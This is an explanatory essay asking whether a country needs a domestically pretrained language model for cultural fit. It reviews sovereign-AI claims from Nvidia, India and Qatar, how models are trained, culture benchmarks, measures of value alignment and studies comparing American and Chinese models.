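# Does a culturally fitting AI model require domestic pretraining?

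## The claim that a country needs its own model

A large language model is a program that learns to predict what comes next in a text by training on a very large body of writing. Further training turns it into an assistant such as ChatGPT. Companies in the United States and China make most of the leading models, and many other governments now see this as a problem. They and their suppliers call the remedy "sovereign AI", meaning models, data and computers under a country's own control. Part of their concern is cultural. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring the values that models express, reports that governments increasingly see foreign-trained models as reflecting other people's norms, and that a growing number of state programs call for audits and local adjustment.

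Suppose a government wants an assistant for its schools or public offices whose answers suit the society that will read them. It can pay a domestic institution to train a model from scratch, further train a model that someone else has released, or leave that model unchanged and give it standing instructions or local documents. Training from scratch costs far more than the other options, and the cultural case for it rests on the strong claim that no amount of later work will make a foreign model fit.

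### Who holds the claim

The claim's best-known advocate is Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. At the World Governments Summit in Dubai on February 12, 2024, Huang told officials that every country should own the production of its intelligence, because its own AI "codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history". He said a developing country should start by putting its language and cultural data "into your own large language model", as NVIDIA reported on its blog. The Circuit's *Jensen Huang* (2024), a news story from the same day, called this a "strong sales pitch", which seems fair, since a country that follows the advice will need many chips, which Nvidia sells. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang on how AI is becoming the next great infrastructure build* (Markovitz and Akram, 2026) reports that Huang made the case again in Davos in January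 2026, describing language and culture as a nation's "fundamental natural resource".

A seller's interest may shape what the claim means, though it does not make the claim false. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* that companies that sell sovereignty to governments also get to define it. They reproduce a world map of Nvidia's national AI projects from a 2024 investor presentation.

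In India, the argument draws on colonial history. Vivek Raghavan, co-founder of the model developer Sarvam AI, told a Bengaluru audience in November 2026 that the country was "exporting data and importing intelligence", much as it once exported cotton and imported cloth, and could become a "digital colony". His argument was mostly economic, but he also said that most AI is English first and that AI for India has to be native to Indian languages (Business Standard, *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony*, 2026).

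BharatGen is a government-funded project under the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay. According to the Department of Science and Technology, its team told a government minister that it was India's first sovereign effort to build a model that truly reflects the nation's diversity. In Outlook Business' *Indian AI Models Critical for Strategic, Cultural Reasons*, BharatGen executive Rishi Bal said that a global model asked about a stranger at the door might advise calling 911, while an Indian's instinct might be to invite the person in and offer water. He also said that the models must clearly reflect India's perspective on Kashmir.

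BharatGen's engineers make the claim in its most testable form. In *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model*, Pundalik, Sawarkar and colleagues (2025) argue that developers must build regional representation into a model from the start of training rather than leave it to later stages. IIT Bombay's *The BharatGen Initiative*, written for general readers, also contrasts this approach with models "adapted from Western models with a bit of Indian data".

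Qatar makes a similar case for Fanar, its Arabic-centered platform. Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) write in *Fanar 2.0* that owning every layer of the system "enables alignment with national values". In Gulf Times' *AI and cultural identity* (2026), officials in Doha speak of AI that reflects the nation's cultural identity, but the article also reports that Qatar Foundation has signed a memorandum of understanding with the American company Scale AI. Yew and colleagues trace South Korean efforts to build national models partly to an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4, which described the ownership of Dokdo, a group of islets, as disputed between Korea and Japan. The South Korean government does not accept that there is a dispute.

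Governments also have reasons unrelated to culture for wanting their own model. Shaastra's *AI for India* (2026) recounts that in June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic, the maker of Claude, to block foreign nationals from its advanced models, and that Indian developers and analysts responded by calling for independent infrastructure. Park (2026), in *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model*, attributes Seoul's urgency about a cybersecurity model to a similar fear of losing access. Gordon (2026), in *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice*, finds that the term refers to protecting personal data in Europe, local industry in the Middle East and much of Asia, and continued access in smaller economies. Any of these reasons might justify a national model by itself, but none bears on cultural fit, because a model that no foreign power can switch off may still answer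 like an American one.

### Who disputes it

Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, told a summit in Jakarta in June 2026 that countries should choose AI for its performance, affordability and security, and that "how the overall value is achieved" should matter more than which country it comes from (AsiaOne's *Choose value over origin* (2026)). OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) argues that few countries can develop frontier models, so most should adapt the best one available. That position suits OpenAI's business, as Huang's suits Nvidia's. The United Arab Emirates' AI minister told Huang in Dubai that "we completely subscribe to that vision", but G42, a company based there, has discussed a specialized ChatGPT for the country, according to Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*. Other developers start from a model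 whose weights, the numbers set during training, are free to download. Tokyo's Sakana AI, for example, sells a Japanese-language model that it made by further training Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model.

Another objection is that "national values" may be too vague a goal for any method to achieve. The objection matters most for testing the claim and comes up again below.

### How developers make a model, and where local content can enter

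Pretraining comes first and costs most. The developer assembles a corpus of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. Write *x*ₜ for the token at position *t* and *p*_θ for the probability that the model, with weights θ, assigns to it. Training adjusts θ to reduce

L(θ) = − Σₜ log *p*_θ(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁).

The sum is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that came next. The formula has no term for truth or values, so the model learns whatever patterns in the corpus help it predict. Developers can add local content at this stage through their choice of text. The result is a base model, which can continue a passage but does not yet behave as an assistant.

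The developer also has to choose a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, which is awkward to change later. This is one of the better technical arguments for starting from scratch. Pundalik and colleagues found that the tokenizer of Meta's Llama needs 16 tokens for an average Malayalam word, while one they built for Indian languages needs 2.67. More tokens per word make answers slower and more expensive. But only some foreign tokenizers have this problem. Sarvam built a translation model for 22 Indian languages on Google's Gemma 3, and in Google DeepMind's *Sarvam AI built a translation model with Gemma 3*, Sarvam's founder Pratyush Kumar praised how few tokens Gemma uses for Indian text. PARAM-1 itself ended up with the tokenizer of Nvidia's Nemotron models.

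Continued pretraining uses the same method as pretraining but starts from the weights of an existing base model. A country can therefore add a local corpus without repeating the original training. For example, Qatar's team built its current model, Fanar-27B, by training Google's Gemma-3-27B on about 120 billion more tokens, roughly an eighth as many as the first generation of Fanar used.

Everything after that, up to the finished assistant, is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer shows the model example requests with the desired answers. Local staff can write those answers and so decide what counts as a good reply to a question about marriage or religion. They may also work from a specification, a written document of how the model should behave. Sarvam AI trained its models of 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (weights) from scratch in India, and its fine-tuning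 data covered risks specific to the country. But the company reports in *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* that the specification behind that data was "inspired by public frontier model constitutions", which come mostly from foreign laboratories.

Preference optimization trains a model on pairs of answers to the same request, where a judge has marked one answer as better. The common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one while keeping the model close to where it started. Local content comes from the judges and the choice of requests. The Fanar team, for example, drew on logs of how people used its service. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and a scoring procedure rewards some of them. Sarvam based its rewards on checks of correctness in areas such as mathematics and coding, and on rubrics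 for the quality of a response. Checking a sum leaves little room for culture, but rubric writers can include plenty of cultural criteria if they choose.

Two other methods adapt a model without changing its weights. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator places before the user's message, and it can name the country, the audience and the customs to respect. Retrieval searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the user's question. Fanar uses retrieval for Islamic content, where a component called Fanar-Sadiq sends questions on religious law, Quranic verses or inheritance to separate specialized handlers. Qatar has also added a filter, a small separate model that checks the main model's inputs and outputs. Its developers trained it on 468,000 pairs of requests and responses, rated for harmlessness and cultural alignment.

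Two of the national programs themselves place cultural work in post-training. In their comparison of the two generations of Fanar, Abbas and colleagues list "cultural alignment" under post-training, as a product of SFT and DPO. Ganesh Ramakrishnan, BharatGen's founding director, told Shaastra that India must control the data, the architecture, the training process "and the values embedded in post-training". His statement seems to conflict with the PARAM-1 team's position that representation cannot wait until post-training, but the team may be referring to languages and facts, and Ramakrishnan to judgments.

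### Who trains the model, and on what text

The claim combines the question of who trains the model with the question of what text it learns from. The research literature tends to combine them too. In *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) found no agreed definition of a sovereign model, so they wrote one from policy documents and industry statements. Under their definition, a sovereign model has a domestic developer, learns from data that is local or selected to reflect the country, and is presented as the national alternative to the dominant models. Two of the ten models they selected, one from Thailand and one from Sweden, are further-trained versions of Llama 3.

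A model trained domestically can still learn mostly from text that is not specific to its country, as PARAM-1 shows. An Indian institution trained it from scratch, with an explicit commitment to Indian representation. In the main phase of pretraining, 3.48 trillion of the 5 trillion tokens were English, drawn from general web crawls that laboratories everywhere use, such as FineWeb-Edu, DCLM and filtered Common Crawl. The other 1.52 trillion were Hindi, and no other Indian language was included. A later phase of 2 trillion tokens was split evenly between Hindi and English. Indians write a good deal of English, so some of the text in those crawls will be Indian. But part of the Hindi text is translated, and translating a foreign textbook into Hindi does not make its content Indian.

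The reverse also happens. Google's research group in India pretrained MuRIL, an older kind of model that analyzes text rather than holding conversations, from scratch on 17 Indian languages (*Analysis of Indic Language Capabilities in LLMs*, 2025). In September 2026 Humain, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, presented an Arabic-language model developed by MiniMax, a Chinese firm. Fanar's makers describe it as having "no dependency on external AI providers", but it is built on weights from Google. Qatar can run those weights without Google's help, so the description is accurate for day-to-day operation, but it is not accurate for training, because Google did the first and largest part.

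A domestic trainer still matters. People who know the country may be better at deciding which documents to discard as low quality, and they may find text that no web crawl contains. Karya, an Indian data company, records recipes and speech from communities whose knowledge is largely offline. One recipe is for a dish of amaltas flowers that the Ho people call *hari ba*. When asked for it, an AI model treated the name as a misspelling and explained how to stir-fry vegetables. But once such material exists as text, a developer can use it in continued pretraining, fine-tuning or a retrieval collection just as well as in pretraining from scratch. The Ho example supports collecting local data but does not show at which stage developers should add it.

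### What would show that domestic pretraining is required

Domestic pretraining is required for cultural fit only if it achieves a level of fit that no cheaper method reaches when done competently. Evidence that foreign models fit badly off the shelf does not establish this, because it does not test what adaptation could achieve. Nor is it enough for a national model to beat a foreign one on local questions, since the advantage might come from fine-tuning or better local documents, which a foreign base model could also have received. Chae and colleagues call the popular belief that national models serve their own users well an "untested claim".

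The cleanest test would compare two models of the same size, one pretrained from scratch at home and the other built on a foreign base model, using the same local text and post-training for both. If the domestic model fitted the culture better, and prompting and retrieval could not close the gap, the claim would have real support. A single cheaper method that matches the domestic model is enough to refute the claim for that country and that measure, while failures of cheaper methods support it only to the extent that they were seriously attempted.

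Qatar unintentionally came fairly close to running this experiment. For the first version of its platform, according to *Fanar* (2025), the team trained one model from scratch and continued training Google's Gemma-2 on the same trillion tokens. Abbas and colleagues call the adapted model the stronger of the two, and the second generation has no flagship trained from scratch. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the adapted model was larger (9 billion parameters against 7 billion) and "stronger" refers to general ability. A model can be capable and still express values that few Qataris share.

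Any such test also needs a measure of fit, which is hard to define because "national values" is a vague term. Much of the research uses measures from social science, such as the World Values Survey, which puts the same questions to people in many countries, or Geert Hofstede's dimensions, which score whole nations on scales such as individualism. *Against 'softmaxing' culture* (2025) grants that these have produced useful findings but objects that they leave out how people make meaning with one another in particular settings. Bal's two examples also show the difficulty. Offering water to a stranger is a custom that varies by household and city, while the line on Kashmir is state policy. A model could get one right and the other wrong, and an Indian citizen might disagree with both.

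## Cultural knowledge and cultural values

In India it is generally bad manners to eat with the left hand. Researchers can test how well a model fits Indian culture on this point in several ways. They can ask whether eating with the left hand is acceptable in India, which shows whether the model knows the rule. They can also describe a dinner there at which a guest called Sarah eats with her left hand, leave out the rule, and ask whether her behavior was acceptable. The model then has to recall the custom and see that it applies. Or they can ask for a judgment, such as whether Sarah was rude, whether her host should mind, or whether the rule is fair to left-handed people.

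A model has cultural knowledge if it correctly answers questions of fact about Indian society, such as whether the rule exists and whether Sarah broke it. It expresses cultural values when it judges how much blame Sarah deserves, a question on which Indians may disagree. The word "values" refers here only to judgments in a model's output. *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024), the source of the scene with Sarah, states that language models do not inherently possess human values.

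A model can have either cultural knowledge or cultural values without the other. It can describe a norm accurately without endorsing it, just as a travel writer can explain a rule they think is silly. It could also reproduce, to the percentage point, the share of Indians who disapprove of alcohol, yet fail to describe what a family in Assam serves at a wedding.

A government choosing a model needs to know whether the model lacks information about a cultural rule or presents the rule as backward. An operator can supply missing information, such as the rule about hands, in a document, but another document may not help if the model can already state the rule and still presents it as backward.

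### How researchers divide up culture

Geert Hofstede distinguished a culture's practices, which an outsider can observe, from the values underneath them. Eating with the right hand is a practice, while the concern for cleanliness and for the host's feelings is closer to a value. In *Fluent but Culturally Distant* (2025), Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues used this division to evaluate Indian models with two tests of values and two of practices.

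Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP*, distinguish four elements of culture. Linguistic form is how people express things, such as how directly a host may correct a guest. Common ground is what everyone at the table knows without being told, including the rule about hands. "Aboutness" is what people find worth mentioning, and values are the goals and norms they hold. Aboutness is easy to miss if one thinks only of knowledge and values. A model might state the rule correctly when asked and give the same judgment of Sarah as her host would, yet leave the rule out of a page of advice on Indian dinners for a foreign visitor.

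*Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) examines 20 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and identifies four ideas of culture in them. Culture as knowledge is a body of facts and traditions, and culture as preference is a set of shared attitudes. Culture as dynamics is how people use both in a particular situation, such as when a host decides whether to say anything to a foreign guest. Culture as bias concerns stereotypes, such as the assumption that Indians who eat with their hands are unclean. The paper finds that most of the prominent benchmarks treat culture as knowledge or preference.

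In practice, the categories are hard to separate. AlKhamissi and colleagues classify NormAd under preference. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) applies the same scheme to training data but puts NormAd under dynamics, and Agarwal and colleagues count it as a test of practices. When Sahu and colleagues had people label texts by type of cultural content, agreement ranged from 0.24 for French texts to 0.57 for Korean ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

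For deciding whether a country needs its own model, NormAd is best treated as a test of cultural knowledge rather than cultural values. The expected answer is what people in the country accept, so a model can get full marks even if its own values conflict with every rule.

### Tests of knowledge

For *CulturalBench*, Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked people to write questions from their own experience, such as what Singaporeans leave on a table to reserve a seat (a packet of tissues). Five people from the country or region then checked each question, and the researchers kept the question only if at least four agreed on an answer. The current version has 1,696 questions on 45 countries and regions.

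CulturalBench has an easy and a hard format. In the easy format, the model picks one of four options. In the hard format, it judges each option true or false and must get all four right, which lowers the success rate of blind guessing from 25% to 6.25%. OpenAI's o1, the best of the 29 models tested, scored 89.6% on the easy format and 61.4% on the hard one, compared with 92.4% for people. Chiu and colleagues suspected that models were guessing by association. To check, they wrote a simple program that ignored the question and picked the option with the closest statistical association with the country's name. It scored 40.4% on the easy format. A good multiple-choice score may therefore partly reflect word associations, such as the one between "China" and "chopsticks".

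In *BLEnD*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem by also having models write short answers. They asked people in 16 countries and regions the same 500 everyday questions, on topics such as school snacks and birthday food, and counted a model's answer as correct if any local respondent had given it. The models they tested averaged 79% on the United States in English and 12% on Ethiopia in Amharic. Those models are now old. The comparison also does not separate knowledge of Ethiopia from command of Amharic, and a model may have one without the other.

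NormAd comes closest to separating knowledge of a rule from the ability to apply it. Rao and colleagues assembled 2,633 short scenes about etiquette in 75 countries and gave models one of three kinds of help: the country's name, the country with a broad value such as hygiene in dining, or the rule itself. A model told only that a scene takes place in India must recall the custom and apply it. If the prompt includes the rule "avoid eating with your left hand", the model only has to apply it. Even with the rule, the best models scored below 82%, while people scored above 95%. Those errors cannot come from ignorance of the custom, so part of what looked like a cultural failing in 2024 was weak reasoning. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the scenes from norms in the Cultural Atlas, which Australian organizations compiled to teach Australians about other societies. NormAd therefore presents each country's customs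 as someone might explain them to a visitor.

Cultural benchmarks can have few questions about any one country. Agarwal and colleagues found 46 questions about India in an earlier version of CulturalBench and 29 suitable scenes in NormAd. Each CulturalBench question about India is therefore worth about two percentage points of a model's score on that set. The team ran every question 120 times, which reduces the effect of randomness in a model's answers but does not enlarge the sample of Indian life. *SANSKRITI*, a benchmark devoted to India, has 21,853 questions covering all 28 states and 8 union territories.

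National exams are another ready source of questions with official answers. SeaExam, for example, draws on school exams in Southeast Asia. An exam tests what an education ministry wants pupils to learn, which may include much history and literature but is unlikely to include customs about using the left hand. Many exam questions also cover mathematics or science, so a high score may reflect general ability. AlKhamissi and colleagues object that SeaExam groups Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label.

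### Tests of values

To measure values, researchers mostly borrow surveys designed for people. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) use 19 of the 290 questions from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. In these questions, people rate actions such as divorce, euthanasia and the death penalty from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable).

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel reduced ten of the survey's questions to two scales. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival to self-expression values. Together they form a map on which each country is a point. Researchers can ask a model the same ten questions, plot it on the map and measure its distance from any country. Agarwal and colleagues compare the model's distance from India with the distance between India and the United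 States. If the model is farther from India than the United States is, an average American would represent Indian values better than the model does. The map is easy to read, but it is based on ten questions, and two societies can be close together on it and still disagree about much else.

GlobalOpinionQA is broader, with 2,203 questions from the Pew Research Center's global surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues compiled it at Anthropic and describe it in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). They compare the probability a model gives each answer with the share of people in each country who chose it.

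In the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2, people rate 36 statements from 1 ("does not describe me at all") to 5 ("describes me extremely well"). The statements cover care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. A person who thinks Sarah did something unclean, not just impolite, is making a purity judgment. According to *D3CODE* (2024), a study of how people in different cultures judge offensive language, the questionnaire suits international comparison because its designers developed and validated it across many cultures.

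### From answers to a measure of fit

One question that Agarwal and colleagues take from GlobalOpinionQA is whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable. Among Indians, 10% called it acceptable, 70% unacceptable and 16% not a moral issue. The American figures were 32%, 16% and 47%. To say how far apart two such sets of answers are, the team uses the Jensen-Shannon distance. Write *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ for the shares of the two groups that chose answer *i*, and *m*ᵢ for the average of the two. Then

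D = √( ½ Σ *p*ᵢ log₂(*p*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ) + ½ Σ *q*ᵢ log₂(*q*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ) ),

and similarity is 1 − D. Identical answers give a similarity of 1, and answers with no overlap give 0. If each country's figures on alcohol are rescaled to add up to 100%, India and the United States have a similarity of about 0.51.

A model may resemble both countries to some extent, so Agarwal and colleagues subtract one similarity from the other. They call the result the cultural alignment differential:

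CAD = Sim(model, India) − Sim(model, US).

Take a question on which India and the United States have a similarity of 0.3. If a model scores 0.5 with India and 0.8 with the United States, the differential is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, and the minus sign means that the model leans American. Whether −0.3 is a large lean depends on how much room there was. The Jensen-Shannon distance obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. The model's distances from the two countries therefore cannot differ by more than the distance between the countries, which is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Dividing by that maximum gives the normalized differential:

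nCAD = −0.3 / 0.7 ≈ −0.43.

The model has gone 43% of the way from neutral to the strongest American lean possible on this question.

Normalizing gives the most weight in a model's average to the questions where Indians and Americans are closest, which are arguably the ones where a lean matters least. On a question where the two countries have a similarity of 0.6, the same raw lean of −0.3 becomes −0.3/0.4 = −0.75. Agarwal and colleagues limited this effect by keeping only the 94 questions with a similarity of 0.6 or less, so normalizing can multiply a lean by 2.5 at most. The raw and normalized leans are both zero whenever a model resembles the two countries equally, whether closely or not, so the plain similarities have to be reported alongside them.

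Haslett and colleagues instead measure how closely a model's relative ratings match a person's. Some people give high ratings to everything, so the team first subtracts each respondent's average rating and divides by the spread of their ratings. They then take the cosine between the model's vector of adjusted ratings and the person's, which after this adjustment is the same as an ordinary correlation. It is high when the model and the person rank things in the same order, for instance when both put loyalty above equality. The method ignores how strict each of them is overall, so two people who both think theft is worse than eating with the left hand could match well even if one judges both acts much more harshly.

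*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) finds that models' answers for all countries sit close together near the middle of most scales. A country whose real scores are near the middle will therefore look well represented by accident, so the paper adjusts its measure to correct for this.

### How far to trust the answers

All these measures assume that a model's answer to a survey question reflects a stable property of the model. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested that assumption in *Randomness, Not Representation* with five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They took 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and changed only the layout, sometimes reversing the order of the options and sometimes asking for the number of an option instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average answers of 15 countries had a standard deviation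 of 0.114, and the change of layout often moved a model's answers by more than that.

The team also studied the models' choices rather than their opinions. They had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and then had the models rate the letters. Asking a model to explain itself before rating strongly affected the results on some cultural dimensions, especially long-term versus short-term orientation, but had no significant effect on others.

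Earlier researchers had reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently by country, based on questions that made it choose between two options. In another experiment, Khan and colleagues also found that it favored some countries over others when it had four options, none of them neutral. When they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries.

People rarely ask an assistant to rate a statement from 1 to 5, so free text is the obvious alternative. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, asked models to imagine surveying a group of random people on a topic and write out each person's reply. The prompts were in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese and did not name a country. Another model marked each reply as for or against, and the researchers compared the share in favor with the share in the World Values Survey. The models' answers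 were still less consistent across repeated runs than repeated samples of human respondents, which correlated with one another at between 0.66 and 0.84. A model's consistency also predicted its fit with a population better than its skill in the language did, so some of the apparent poor fit may be noise. The method also blurs the distinction between knowledge and values, because a model can describe what people would say without sharing their views.

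*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) gives models an earlier version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire in six languages and finds that their apparent values change with the language. It treats the questionnaire as a supplementary check and relies mainly on the models' decisions.

There are good replies to the critique. Khan and colleagues say that their work does not show that such evaluations are fundamentally invalid. They also found that a few of Hofstede's dimensions predict the rest poorly for human populations as well as for models. Researchers can average out the effects of layout. Agarwal and colleagues asked each opinion question with its options in every possible order, up to 24, and used ten differently worded prompts for the cultural map. Above all, noise should scatter results in all directions. If many models lean the same way on several questionnaires and in several formats,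 instability is a poor explanation, although a bias common to all multiple-choice tests might still explain the pattern.

A large lean that persists when the wording and format change is worth taking seriously, unlike a small gap between two models on a single questionnaire or a ranking from one layout. Refusals can also limit which models are compared. Haslett and colleagues excluded five of 20 models from their main World Values Survey comparison because those models declined to answer some items on all 20 attempts.

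### Whose values count

Even a perfectly reliable test needs something to compare the model with, and most researchers use a country's average answers. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that these averages hide considerable disagreement within countries but defend them as a necessary simplification. People in the same country disagree even about everyday facts. In BLEnD, an average of 3.16 out of five local respondents gave the most common answer to a question. On moral questions, disagreement within a country can exceed the difference between countries. Haslett and colleagues found that the average Chinese answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2 were slightly closer to the answers of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people.

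The case for the national survey is still strong. Its samples are large and anyone can check them. It includes people who never write online, and it represents minorities in proportion to their numbers, provided that researchers compare the whole spread of answers and not just the mean. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that the spread itself is characteristic of a culture. Some Danes oppose abortion, for example, but the issue divides Denmark much less than it divides the United States. Without such a public standard, a minister or a company could define "our values" however they liked, and nobody could show that a national model had failed to reflect them.

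One argument against copying a culture's spread of opinion is that an assistant talks to one person at a time. Copying the Indian spread of opinion on alcohol would mean telling roughly seven users in ten that drinking is wrong and one in ten that it is fine. If the assistant always gave the majority's answer instead, the minority would never hear its own view. Some majority attitudes also harm people. Hershcovich and colleagues see no simple solution, because developers should both respect a culture's values and protect its marginalized members, and these aims can conflict. They advise working with people from the culture, who are best placed to judge which of its attitudes outsiders may challenge.

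AlKhamissi and colleagues add that a state's borders seldom match those of a culture, and that taking a majority vote as the correct answer treats disagreement as an error when it is a normal part of cultural life. In *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025) go further and argue that cultural alignment has meaning only in individual interactions and is not a property of a model. They borrow the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's example of a twitch and a wink, which are the same movement with different meanings. Sarah might likewise use her left hand out of ignorance, because her right arm is injured, or as a deliberate insult. A good answer about the rule would also be different for a tourist than for the parent of a left-handed child.

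This better describes what people want from an assistant, but it is hard to use for choosing one, because a ministry deciding between two models needs some general comparison. The ministry could collect realistic requests from many kinds of citizens and have people like them judge the replies, which is close to the user feedback and fieldwork that Orlowski and colleagues recommend. That costs more than a questionnaire. Agarwal and colleagues propose adaptability as the goal, so that a model picks up cues about a user's background and adjusts. To do this well, a model would need broad knowledge of the country's communities more than a fixed national outlook.

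Governments may want models to follow official positions instead. Haslett and colleagues note that China requires its companies' models to embed socialist values, which is a state position, like India's on Kashmir. A model can follow the government's position closely but match the public's values poorly, or the reverse, so anyone who claims that a model reflects national values needs to specify whether they mean the government's or the public's. Researchers cannot always use surveys to distinguish the two. The World Values Survey data that Haslett and colleagues used have no Chinese answers to some questions about security and political regimes, where comparing the public's views with the government's would be most useful.

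## Surveys of American and Chinese models

Chinese companies pretrain large models from scratch in China, where the government requires those models to embed socialist values. If domestic pretraining were enough to give a model its country's values, Chinese models should answer questionnaires more like Chinese people than like Americans. If they do not, domestic pretraining is not enough by itself. A country might still need its own model, since the Chinese companies may never have tried to match public opinion.

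### Ten models from each country

Haslett and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They tested ten models from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Moonshot, and ten from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Each model answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2 and the 19 World Values Survey questions about which actions are justifiable. The questions were in English or Chinese, and the system prompt called the model Chinese, called it American or did not mention nationality. The team asked each question 20 times in each of the six combinations of language and prompt, then averaged the answers. They compared the models' answers with those of about 500 people from each country for the moral questionnaire, and of 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents for the survey.

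Every model they could score was closer to the Americans on both questionnaires. To see whether the maker's country changed this, the team fitted a regression. Leaving out the error term, it predicts the similarity *s* between one person's ratings and one model's ratings as

*s* = β₀ + β₁*N* + β₂*O* + β₃*NO*.

Here *N* is +½ for a Chinese respondent and −½ for an American one, and *O* is +½ for a Chinese model and −½ for an American one. β₁ is therefore the average difference between a model's similarity to Chinese respondents and its similarity to Americans, and β₃ is how much that difference changes with the model's origin. On the World Values Survey, β₁ was −.30 and β₃ was .03. Both groups of models were thus more similar to Americans than to Chinese respondents, American models by about .315 and Chinese models by about .285, a difference roughly a tenth smaller. On the moral questionnaire,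 the model's origin had no significant effect on this difference in the same analysis, though a very small effect appeared when the team also varied the persona and language.

Language and persona had small effects too. On the World Values Survey, similarity was .042 higher when the language of the questions matched the respondent's nationality, .038 higher when the persona matched, and .008 higher when the model's origin matched. The corresponding figures on the moral questionnaire were .017, .014 and .004. By a rough calculation from the survey figures, a Chinese model that is told it is Chinese and questioned in Chinese would keep about two thirds of the American tilt. The Chinese persona moved the American models slightly further toward Chinese respondents than it moved the Chinese models on the World Values Survey, but the reverse was true on the moral questionnaire.

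Haslett and colleagues then removed parts of each questionnaire to find the source of the tilt. On the moral questionnaire, only removing the statements about care reduced it. Americans and models rated those statements higher than any others, while Chinese respondents gave them average ratings. On the World Values Survey, the items on homosexuality, casual sex, corporal punishment and claiming government benefits to which one is not entitled mattered most. The Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than the American models did, although Americans rate it as more justifiable than Chinese respondents do.

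Average Chinese answers to the moral questionnaire also lean slightly toward individual Americans, so the questionnaire might make anyone look American. But the team found that each of the 20 models leaned substantially further that way than the average Chinese answers did, so the questionnaire alone does not explain the models' lean.

The finding covers personal morality much better than politics, where a Chinese company has the most reason to intervene. But Chinese companies' models differ even on politics. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) found that some of them openly criticize the Chinese government.

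### Studies that find a national difference

*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026) concludes nearly the opposite, that models reflect the values of the countries that developed them. Negru and colleagues thought questionnaire items were too unlike ordinary conversation, so they collected statements from the debating website Kialo, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned". They kept 281 that bore on at least one of Hofstede's six dimensions and scored what agreement with each one implied, from −2 to +2. For example, agreeing that unpaid internships should be banned counts toward low "power distance" (acceptance of hierarchy). Two American models (GPT-4.1 and Llama 3) then judged the statements in English, and two Chinese models (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5) judged them in Chinese.

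In the main comparison, the two pairs of models differed in the same direction as Americans and Chinese people on all six dimensions. However, this comparison used only the statements on which the two pairs had disagreed, which makes any difference look bigger but does not determine its direction. The paper also gives each model's average over all the relevant statements. Averaged by country, these scores still match the direction on five dimensions and tie on the sixth (uncertainty avoidance), but the gaps are at most about 0.23 on a scale four points wide.

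Differences between models from the same country were often larger. On power distance, GPT (−0.10) scored close to Qwen (−0.04), and Llama (−0.52) scored close to DeepSeek (−0.43). Negru and colleagues report that Qwen's answers fit Chinese values closely on every dimension, but that DeepSeek had low power distance and was the most indulgent of the four, which does not match Hofstede's scores for China. They suggest that the two models may capture different but equally valid sides of Chinese culture, or that DeepSeek's makers had international users in mind. With two models per country, it is hard to tell a national pattern from the habits of one company. The same four models also scored the statements, although human annotators checked a sample and mostly agreed with the scores.

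Segerer (2025), in *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared DeepSeek-R1 with ChatGPT and Gemini on a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. Respondents read 40 short portraits of people, such as a man who wants to get ahead in life, and rate how similar they are to each. All three models gave high ratings to portraits of kindness and concern for others. DeepSeek gave markedly lower ratings than the other two to portraits of ambition and power, which Segerer connects with collectivist culture. The estimated effect was −2.08, with a 95% interval from −5.28 to −0.10, so its size is very uncertain. Segerer had also predicted that DeepSeek would put more weight on concern for others, but it did not.

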